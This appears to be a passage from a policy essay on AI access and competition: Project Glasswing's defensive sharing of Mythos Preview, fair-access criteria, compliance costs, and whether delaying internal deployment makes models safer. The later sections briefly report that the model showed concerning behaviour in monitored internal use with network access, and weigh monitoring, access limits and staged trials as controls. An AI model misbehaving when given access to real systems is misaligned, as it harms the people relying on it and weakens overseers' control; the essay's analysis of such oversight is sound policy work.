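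Project Glasswing suggests a compromise in which a developer shares a model with rivals for defensive work but not for AI development. Anthropic named Google, which trains competing models, among its launch partners. The programme's terms let Google use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own software, but not to build its next AI model. This gave a rival the defensive benefit while leaving Anthropic's lead in AI research intact. Anthropic says that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

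Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access also lets AI companies help decide which security firms get the best tools. OpenAI responds by using objective criteria and identity checks so that legitimate defenders of all sizes can qualify, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. A law could require developers to publish such criteria, explain refusals and allow appeals.

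Requiring developers to treat buyers fairly is much safer for models already on sale than for unreleased ones. If the public can buy a model, supplying it to a rival's coding tool adds little danger, and the developer could still refuse a buyer that had broken its terms. Unreleased models should go only to users who meet security conditions, whichever company employs them.

Safety rules can affect competition too, because some of their costs don't depend on a company's size. If setting up an inventory of internal models and a reporting system costs $5 million, that is 1% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but only 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. Standard templates would help smaller developers, as would charging them less for official tests.

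### Whether slower internal use would make AI safer

For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before using a model, Mythos Preview, widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that, by Anthropic's account, the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic was most worried about long tasks with network access, which it had found hard to test in advance.

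Opponents of delay can argue that developers learn what is wrong with a model when their staff use it, so customers would be less safe if staff used it less. Supporters can reply that a day was too short and that the model misbehaved while it had access to real systems.

A limited trial could meet both concerns, though it would take longer. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a developer must run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At 10 tasks per person per day, that would take 100 people 30 days or 3,000 people one day. The fault would occur about three times on average in either case, but in a small trial the developer can limit what the agents can reach and have someone watch them closely, so each occurrence should do less damage.

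Delay would also set back defenders. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If a 30-day wait for internal use also held up Anthropic's partners, they would lose 8% to 17% of their head start in fixing flaws. Safety researchers would also lose time with the best available tool. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. But the loss from waiting would be smaller than this suggests, because staff would still have the previous model.

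The same wait would also slow the research that makes models more capable, giving people more time to build controls. OpenAI built a monitor that follows whole sessions during the period when its mathematics model was withdrawn. Whether slower use improves safety on balance therefore depends on whether early access helps capability research more than it helps work on controls.

A developer could measure this by giving a new model to randomly chosen safety and capabilities teams 30 days before the others. Outside experts would judge each team's work without knowing which teams had the model, and the developer would count the serious faults that the early users found. The experiment would be imperfect because there are few teams and they share their results. If safety teams gained more than capabilities teams from early access and found most of the faults, regulators could let them start before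 everyone else. If the serious faults appeared only after thousands of people had the model, a long delay would do less good, and regulators should put more weight on monitoring and limits on what agents can reach.
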